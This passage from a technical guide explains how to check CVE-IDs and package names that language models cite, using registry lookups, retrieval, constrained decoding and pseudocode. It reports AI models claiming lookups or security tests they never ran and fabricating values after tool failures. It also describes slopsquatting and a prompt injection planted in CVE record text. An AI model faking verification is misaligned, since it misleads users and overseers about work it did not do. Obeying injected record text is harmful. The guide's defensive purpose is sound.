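A CVE-ID shows that a CNA accepted a report of a vulnerability and gave it an ID, not that the CNA reproduced the flaw. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explains that MITRE and most other CNAs that cover other people's software "operate on the honor system". They trust the person who requests the ID to have checked the facts, because they often lack the money, software or information to do it themselves.

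The CVE Program has good reason not to make CNAs reproduce every flaw before assigning an ID, because a real flaw could then go unnamed while attackers were using it. The rules therefore favour assignment in unclear cases and let the CNA reject a record later. Here the rejection came about three days after the first public objection. There were also few fakes compared with the 7,815 records that CNAs had published in June.

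This defence explains why MITRE didn't test the code, but not why nobody asked SQLite's developers. Hipp wrote on 4 August that MITRE had not tried to contact them. One forum user compared MITRE to a librarian or a newspaper of record, which reports what others have claimed without vouching for it. Another, nyan, replied that MITRE had assigned these IDs as an ordinary CNA and was responsible under the rules for keeping accurate records and contacting the supplier. nyan has the stronger argument, since MITRE chose to assign the IDs and Khartskhaev took less than five hours to see that one of the reports was false.

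A software project can prevent such cases by becoming the CNA for its own products, as the maker of the download tool curl has done. Hipp looked at the instructions and decided it was too much bureaucracy. The agenda for the CVE Program board's meeting on 5 August included a new version of the CNA rules and a pilot for AI researchers as CNAs, but not the SQLite records.

### Names registered after a model invents them

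Some registries let the public choose names. On PyPI and npm, the main package registries for Python and JavaScript, anyone with an email address can publish a package under an unused name. An attacker can therefore ask a model for code, note which of the packages it recommends don't exist, and publish malware under one of those names. A programmer who later receives the same recommendation and follows it will install the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

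*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) measured how much opportunity models give such attackers by comparing the package names that 16 models recommended with the registries' full lists. The comparison covered 576,000 code samples, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are out of date. The models invented 205,474 different names, and about 45% of invented names came back every time the researchers repeated the prompt, so an attacker can predict which names are worth registering.

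Newer measurements vary with the size of the model:

| Study | Models | Invented share of package names |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 16 models from 2023 and 2024 | 5.2% commercial, 21.7% open-source |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) | Eight models, some of them very small | 24.7% (Python) |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, November 2026 version | Five leading models from October 2025 to March 2026 | 3.6% to 5.0% |

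The five leading models were about as accurate as the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the one with openly available weights, was no longer behind the others. All five invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models.

Checking the names is error-prone. Earlier versions of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* used lists of packages from 2025. Rechecking the names against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Some packages had been too new for the old lists, but more often the model's code was correct and used a module whose name differs from its package's name. In the study of eight models, treating Python's built-in modules as missing packages would have raised the rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

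Attackers don't seem to register many of these names. Of 2,282 names that the five leading models had invented, 25 (1.1%) appeared in a registry within about six months. One of the resulting packages contained malware, and nobody had inspected the contents of most of the others. The list of names that all five models invented had been public by accident for most of that time. A comparison with unpublished names showed no visible difference, though the study was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also recommended at least 23 names under which registries had previously found and removed malware.

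An existence check no longer catches an invented package name once an attacker has registered it. As Joseph Spracklen told Communications of the ACM, "now that package is on the master list." A record match can also fail, because the attacker writes the record. Spracklen and colleagues point out that an attacker can add convincing documentation and a source code page, which may mislead even a careful programmer.

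An attacker can't easily fake a registration date. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training text ended, since the model couldn't have learned about it. For a model that can search the web, the better cutoff is the date it wrote the text. The same test works for CVE-IDs, because the registry stores the date a CNA reserved each one. If a report is older than the reservation, its author can't have known the ID, even if the record now seems to fit.

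CVE-IDs are much less exposed to this attack because outsiders can request an ID but normally can't choose its number. CNAs hold blocks of reserved IDs (CVE Program board minutes, 19 August 2026) and assign them to the reports they accept. Suppose an attacker discovers that models often cite CVE-1900-63902 for a flaw in Larkspur. The attacker could submit a false report about Larkspur, as the GitHub account did about SQLite, but the CNA would give it a different number.

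An invented CVE-ID can become real by chance if a CNA later assigns that number. The new record will almost certainly concern a different product, so comparing the record with the model's claim can catch the error. Only someone who controlled a CNA could do this deliberately, by picking a number in its block that models often invent and writing a record to match.

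## Building the lookup into a system that uses a language model

A program can consult the registry before a language model writes a report, while the model is generating the digits of a CVE-ID, or after the report is finished.

| | Retrieve records first | Check afterwards | Restrict generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A product name and the records that a search finds for it | A finished report | A list of permitted CVE-IDs and control over the model's choice of tokens |
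| Steps | Search, give the model the records, let it cite only those | Extract each ID, look it up, compare the record with the text | At each step, block every token that would lead off the list |
| Output | A report that cites only retrieved records | The same report with a result beside each ID | A report in which every ID is on the list |
| Main failures | The search misses the right record, or the model picks the wrong one | Wrong IDs pass if the program checks only existence; poor matching raises false alarms | The model picks a real ID that belongs to another flaw |

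### Retrieving the records first

A registry search for the mail server Larkspur might find six records, which the program labels R1 to R6 and puts in the model's input. To cite the fourth record, the model writes "R4", and the program replaces the label with the CVE-ID. The model can't miscopy the CVE-ID because it only writes the label. If it cites R9, the program can reject the citation without another lookup.

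Having a model choose from retrieved identifiers works only as well as the search. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, had three models find medical terms in hospital discharge summaries and give each its code from SNOMED CT, a large medical vocabulary. When the models wrote codes from memory, between 19% and 55% of the distinct codes didn't exist. In the retrieval version, a program found the five codes whose names were closest in meaning to each term, and the model chose among them. GPT-5.2 then produced no nonexistent codes, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced one each.

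But only 16% to 20% of the retrieval version's answers were right, compared with 68% to 72% in the most similar test without retrieval. Born and colleagues used a general-purpose search and didn't try to improve it, so the right code may often have been missing from the five. They also work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing tool, and an automated system supplied many of the reference answers, so the exact percentages are open to doubt.

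A search engine built for medical coding can give much better results. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) tested 33 models with one on a primary care classification. Most models invented almost no codes, and 28 of the 33 scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The task was easier because that classification has far fewer codes than SNOMED CT.

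The intrusion detection study by Di Filippo and colleagues comes closest to a test on CVE-IDs, but its input already included the relevant CVEs, so it didn't test the search. CVE records are harder to search because many have "n/a" as the product name, so a program should search the descriptions as well as the product fields.

The model's options should also include "none of these records". A flaw may have no record, as with the silently fixed ones that Ding and colleagues describe, and if the only options are R1 to R6, the model will then cite a wrong one.

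### Checking afterwards

Checking the IDs after the report is finished works on text from any source, including a person or a model that runs on someone else's servers. But if the check only confirms that each ID exists, it will miss misattributed IDs, such as the ten that ChatGPT produced in the test by Abdullah and colleagues.

Born and colleagues' data show how little an existence check can achieve. In one of their tests, the models received the exact phrases to code and had only to supply the codes:

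| Model | Correct codes | Correct codes after removing nonexistent ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 48.1% |

About half to two-thirds of the codes that pass are still wrong, because they belong to some other medical term.

Unlike CVE-IDs, SNOMED CT codes have a check digit, which is calculated with Verhoeff's method. By Born and colleagues' figures, 96% to 99% of the distinct nonexistent codes from language models broke the format rules, so a program could have rejected them without the registry. In most tests, the cause was almost always a wrong check digit. Random digits would fail the check only 90% of the time. The models may have done worse than chance because many of their codes were near-copies of real ones, and the check always catches a single wrong digit. This is good evidence that adding a check digit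 to CVE-IDs would expose most made-up ones.

When a program finds an ID that isn't in the registry, it should give the model candidate records to choose from or leave the ID out. If it only prompts the model for another ID, the model may produce one that exists but belongs to a different vulnerability, which an existence check can't catch. If the registry lists 70% of plausible numbers, at least one of three random guesses will pass the check 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³).

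### Restricting generation to a list

In restricted generation, software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest:

restricted probability of a token = its original probability / total original probability of all permitted tokens

To find the permitted tokens quickly, the software stores the list as a trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share a branch. After the model writes "CVE-1900-204", the software follows the branch for that string and permits only tokens that lead to a listed ID.

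In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) prove that their method always produces a string from the list. They tested it on lists of up to 100,000 strings, which took 67 milliseconds to prepare. The CVE list has more than four times as many entries. Commercial models accept much shorter lists. Xu and Bouyarmane report limits of 1,000 values for OpenAI and about 120 for Google's Gemini, but these come from 2024 documentation and may have changed.

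*Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026) restricts models to valid customs codes and cites a model that could write only valid codes for causes of death. The list of allowed outputs doesn't have to include everything that exists. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) mentions leaving out items that are too old, and a CVE list could similarly leave out rejected IDs.

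Being on the list guarantees that an ID exists, but not that it belongs to the flaw in the text. Suppose a model is trying to name the Larkspur flaw and assigns these probabilities:

| ID | What it is | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-1900-63902 | Unassigned | 90% | 0% |
| CVE-1900-31188 | A flaw in a photo gallery | 6% | 60% |
| CVE-1900-20417 | The correct ID | 4% | 40% |

The restriction raises the chance of a correct answer from 4% to 40%. It also raises the chance of a misattributed ID, which an existence check can't catch, from 6% to 60%. Without the restriction, the same check would have caught the most likely answer. The restriction also hides the model's original uncertainty, so a program that uses token probabilities as a warning should save the probabilities from before the restriction.

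Restricting the output token by token can distort the choice further. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out to correct this problem. Suppose a list contains only CVE-1900-31188 and CVE-1900-20417, and the model writes each final number in two pieces. It gives 311 a probability of 60% and 204 a probability of 40%. After 311 it gives 88 only 1%, but after 204 it gives 17 a probability of 90%. The whole numbers therefore have probabilities of 0.6% and 36%, so a choice in proportion to them would be 20417 about 98% of the time. But the software permits 311 as a first piece and then forces 88, so it produces 31188 60% of the time.

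Restricting the model's output works best with a short list. A program can retrieve 20 records for Larkspur and allow the model to answer only with one of their labels or the word "none". A list this short fits within the providers' limits. The program should still check the result, since the model may choose the wrong label.

### Why ordinary software should run the check

Many current models can query a registry through a tool, a program that the model calls by writing a request in a set format. Telling the model to verify every CVE-ID before it answers leaves the user with only the model's output as evidence that the lookup happened and confirmed the ID.

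A model can report a lookup result when no lookup has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 runs in which commercial models made no tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, processed the final answer first and stopped before running the tool, so the answer gave a result the model had predicted. Several of the models tested are now old, and the harness partly caused the problem, but a user who read only the answer couldn't have known that no tool had run.

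*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises a part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) about 886 sessions in which staff used a near-final version of Claude Mythos 5. One user wanted to find bugs in a credential-storage feature. The model opened a test session to look into a possible naming conflict and did nothing in it, but reported that one customer's requests could log in with another customer's credentials. When the user objected, the model confirmed that the session contained "zero events" and admitted that it had never looked.

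In another session, the model called a changed workflow "verified end-to-end" after checking it only offline. The user ran it and immediately got an error. Anthropic counted 16 cases, about one for every 55 sessions, in which the model claimed to have done or verified something it hadn't. Claude did the initial screening, so there may have been more. Anthropic has released newer models since, but the case shows that even a very capable model can invent a security test.

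The problem occurs at more than one company. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that an internal OpenAI model made up earnings figures when it couldn't find them. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gives the example of an agent that says a download succeeded when it has fabricated the file.

Models also misreport the results of lookups that did run. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made a tool return unusable data and counted how often Gemini 2.5 Flash stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for not having one. With typical instructions, the model never did either when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success, the rate was 8.1% for an empty result and 45.3% when the tool had blanked out the value.

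The NVD's empty list with a success code is one such response, so software should convert it to "not found" before the model sees it. Sethi and colleagues got a similar benefit by making the model begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had worked. This cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. When the program makes the query, it can write that line itself.

Incomplete results can also mislead a model. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four models 2,100 times on tasks with a faulty tool. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. When the tool returned a shortened but plausible result, the rate across all four models was 38%. In one case, a model added up half the rows of a table and reported a total of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A model that reads only the first page of a long list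 of CVE records could make the same mistake.

Using a second model as a judge didn't solve this. In an early version of Kaynar and colleagues' system, a model rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were right. The improved version used ordinary code to check whether the values in an answer appeared in the tool's output and to recalculate totals, though a model still supervised the individual steps. Wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, so this kind of checking helps but is far from complete.

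*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) argues for a similar check on the names of tools. It calls the mechanism "intentionally trivial" and argues that the important part is running it outside the model, before anything acts on the name. The same is true of CVE-IDs, since a dozen lines of code can compare a string with a registry's response.

The program should save the request it sent as well as the response. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) found that all ten harnesses it measured altered some requests between the model and the tool. A program that looks up CVE-2021-44228 should therefore confirm that the record it gets back has that ID.

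### Treating record text as data

The text of a CVE record comes from outside parties, and many CNAs accept a reporter's description without checking it. Somebody could submit a description that ends with an instruction to mark the citation as verified. This is a prompt injection, an input written to override a model's instructions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking such attacks, so builders can't assume that newer models resist them better.

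Ordinary code that compares product names and version numbers can't follow an instruction in a description. A model that judges doubtful matches should receive the record as marked quoted text, have no access to tools, and be able to answer only "same", "different" or "unclear". Restricted generation suits this well because there are only three allowed answers. An injected instruction could still produce a wrong verdict, but it couldn't make the model send an email or change a file. The program also shouldn't run any code that a record links to, and should display the record as plain text so that a web browser doesn't execute any code in it.

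### The procedure

The following pseudocode checks every CVE-ID in a report:

```
for each citation in extract(report):
    id = normalise(citation.text)

    if not well_formed(id):
        save(citation, "malformed", time_now)
        continue with the next citation

    reply = request_record(id)
    if reply is "no record":
        reply = request_id_state(id)

    if reply is a timeout, a refusal or unreadable:
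        label = "registry unavailable"
    else if reply is "no such ID":
        label = "not found"
    else if reply.id is different from id:
        label = "registry unavailable"
    else if reply.state is RESERVED:
        label = "reserved"
    else if reply.state is REJECTED:
        label = "rejected"
    else if reply.state is PUBLISHED:
        label = match(citation.claim, reply.record)
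    else:
        label = "registry unavailable"

    save(citation, id, label, request, reply, time_now)
```

`extract` uses a loose pattern so that it also finds "cve 2021-44228" and IDs with a typographic dash. It must take the whole run of digits. `normalise` changes only capitals, spaces and dashes, never digits. `well_formed` then applies the strict pattern and rejects impossible years.

The program also needs to know what the text claims about each ID. The simplest way to find out is to have the model fill in a short form for every citation, with the product, version and type of flaw. The form and the prose might not match, so the program should use the form to build the sentence the user reads.

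`match` compares the form with the record and returns "verified", "mismatched" or "unclear". The last is for records that lack the necessary details. Each result leads to a different message:

| Result | What the user sees | Check again after |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | "Matches the CVE record", with the record and the date of the check | One day |
| Mismatched | The report's claim and the record side by side, with the differences marked | One day |
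| Unclear | "The record exists but lacks details. Compare it yourself." | One day |
| Rejected | "Withdrawn. Do not rely on this ID", with the reason if there is one | One day |
| Reserved | "A CNA has reserved this number but has published no details" | One hour |
| Not found | "No CNA holds this number. It may be miscopied or invented." | One hour |
| Registry unavailable | "Not checked" | A few minutes |
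| Malformed | "Not a valid CVE-ID", with the original text | Not needed |

The intervals are suggestions. They are short for reserved and missing IDs because either may soon have a record.

"Verified" could mislead users into thinking that somebody has reproduced the flaw, so the message refers only to the record. The program should display the message directly, because a model that rewrites it might turn "not checked" into "no problems found".

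### One report with four citations

Suppose a model writes a security report on 5 December 2026 that contains the four citations below. The last ID is the invented one from the Larkspur example, so its example prefix again stands for an ordinary year.

| Citation | What the report claims | What the registry returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-44228 | Log4j 2.14.1 lets an attacker run code | Published: Apache Log4j2, from 2.0-beta9 to 2.15.0 with a few exceptions; an attacker can run code | Verified |
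| CVE-2014-0160 | Log4j 2.14.1 leaks data to attackers | Published: OpenSSL 1.0.1 before 1.0.1g; an attacker can read memory | Mismatched |
| CVE-2026-51302 | SQLite 3.41 uses memory after freeing it | Rejected | Rejected |
| CVE-1900-63902 | Larkspur lets an outsider run commands | No record, and no CNA holds the number | Not found |

All four strings have the right form, so the format test passes every one.

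To verify the first citation, the program has to treat "Log4j" and "Apache Log4j2" as the same product and interpret the version range correctly. The record excludes three security releases, 2.3.1, 2.12.2 and 2.12.3, so a program that checked only the two ends of the range would wrongly accept a report about version 2.12.2.

The second ID belongs to Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. The ID would pass an existence check. The type of flaw roughly fits the report's claim, because Heartbleed leaks data, but the product and version don't. An administrator who trusted the citation might update OpenSSL and believe that Log4j was safe. The program can offer to search for Log4j, but it shouldn't replace the ID automatically, because several CVE-IDs concern Log4j and the report's claim may fit none of them.

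The third citation shows why the program has to save the date of each lookup. Before MITRE rejected the false SQLite records at the end of July 2026, the program would have returned "verified" for it. A program that keeps its results can recheck old citations every day and notify readers of a July report if MITRE has since rejected one of its IDs. A user who receives only the December result learns that the ID was rejected, but not what was wrong with the advisory.

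For the fourth citation, the program can add that it searched for Larkspur and found CVE-1900-20417, which describes a similar flaw. A person then has to decide whether the citation should have used that ID. If the search finds nothing, the user should treat the warning about the server as unconfirmed rather than disproved.

### Delay, caching and the cost of mistakes

At the NVD's recommended pace of one request every six seconds, checking a report that cites 12 different IDs takes about a minute, even if it repeats them. Users can read the report in the meantime if the program marks each ID as "checking". Software that acts on the report automatically, such as by installing updates, should wait for the results.

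A service that checks 10,000 IDs a day would need almost 17 hours at that pace. Many reports cite the same few IDs, so it helps to cache responses (store them for reuse). If the cache answers 80% of the queries, the remaining 2,000 take a little over three hours. A local copy of the registry reduces the number of live queries further. The program should store the registry's response, not just the label, because the same record may match one report and contradict the next. It shouldn't cache a failed connection as "not found".

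Whether a person should check an ID by hand depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much damage it would do. If p is the probability that the ID is wrong, M the cost of missing the error and c the cost of checking, a check pays for itself when

p × M > c

Suppose a check takes five minutes and a missed error wastes four hours. Checking then saves time on average if the probability p that an ID is wrong is above 5/240, or about 2%. In the earlier matching example, where 70 of 970 IDs were misattributed, 63 of the 108 warnings (58%) were right, so it made sense to check every ID with a warning. Only 0.8% of the 862 IDs without a warning were wrong, too few to justify checking them all.

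With these figures, following up the 108 warnings takes nine hours, and the seven missed errors waste another 28. Without any matching, the 70 misattributed IDs would waste 280 hours. But false alarms make people careless. If reviewers ignored half the warnings, about 32 more errors would get through and waste around 126 hours.

More serious mistakes justify more checking. If a missed error could leave a hospital's server open to attack and lead to 40 hours of work, checking an ID is worthwhile when the probability that it is wrong exceeds about 0.2%, and somebody should check all 970 IDs by hand.

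Deleting a flagged ID is riskier than showing a warning, because other people may be using a reserved ID to refer to a flaw under attack. If the system keeps the ID and labels it "reserved", the reader can still search for it. A publisher might reasonably hold back a report with a mismatched or rejected ID until someone has looked at it, but a registry outage shouldn't stop an urgent security warning from going out.
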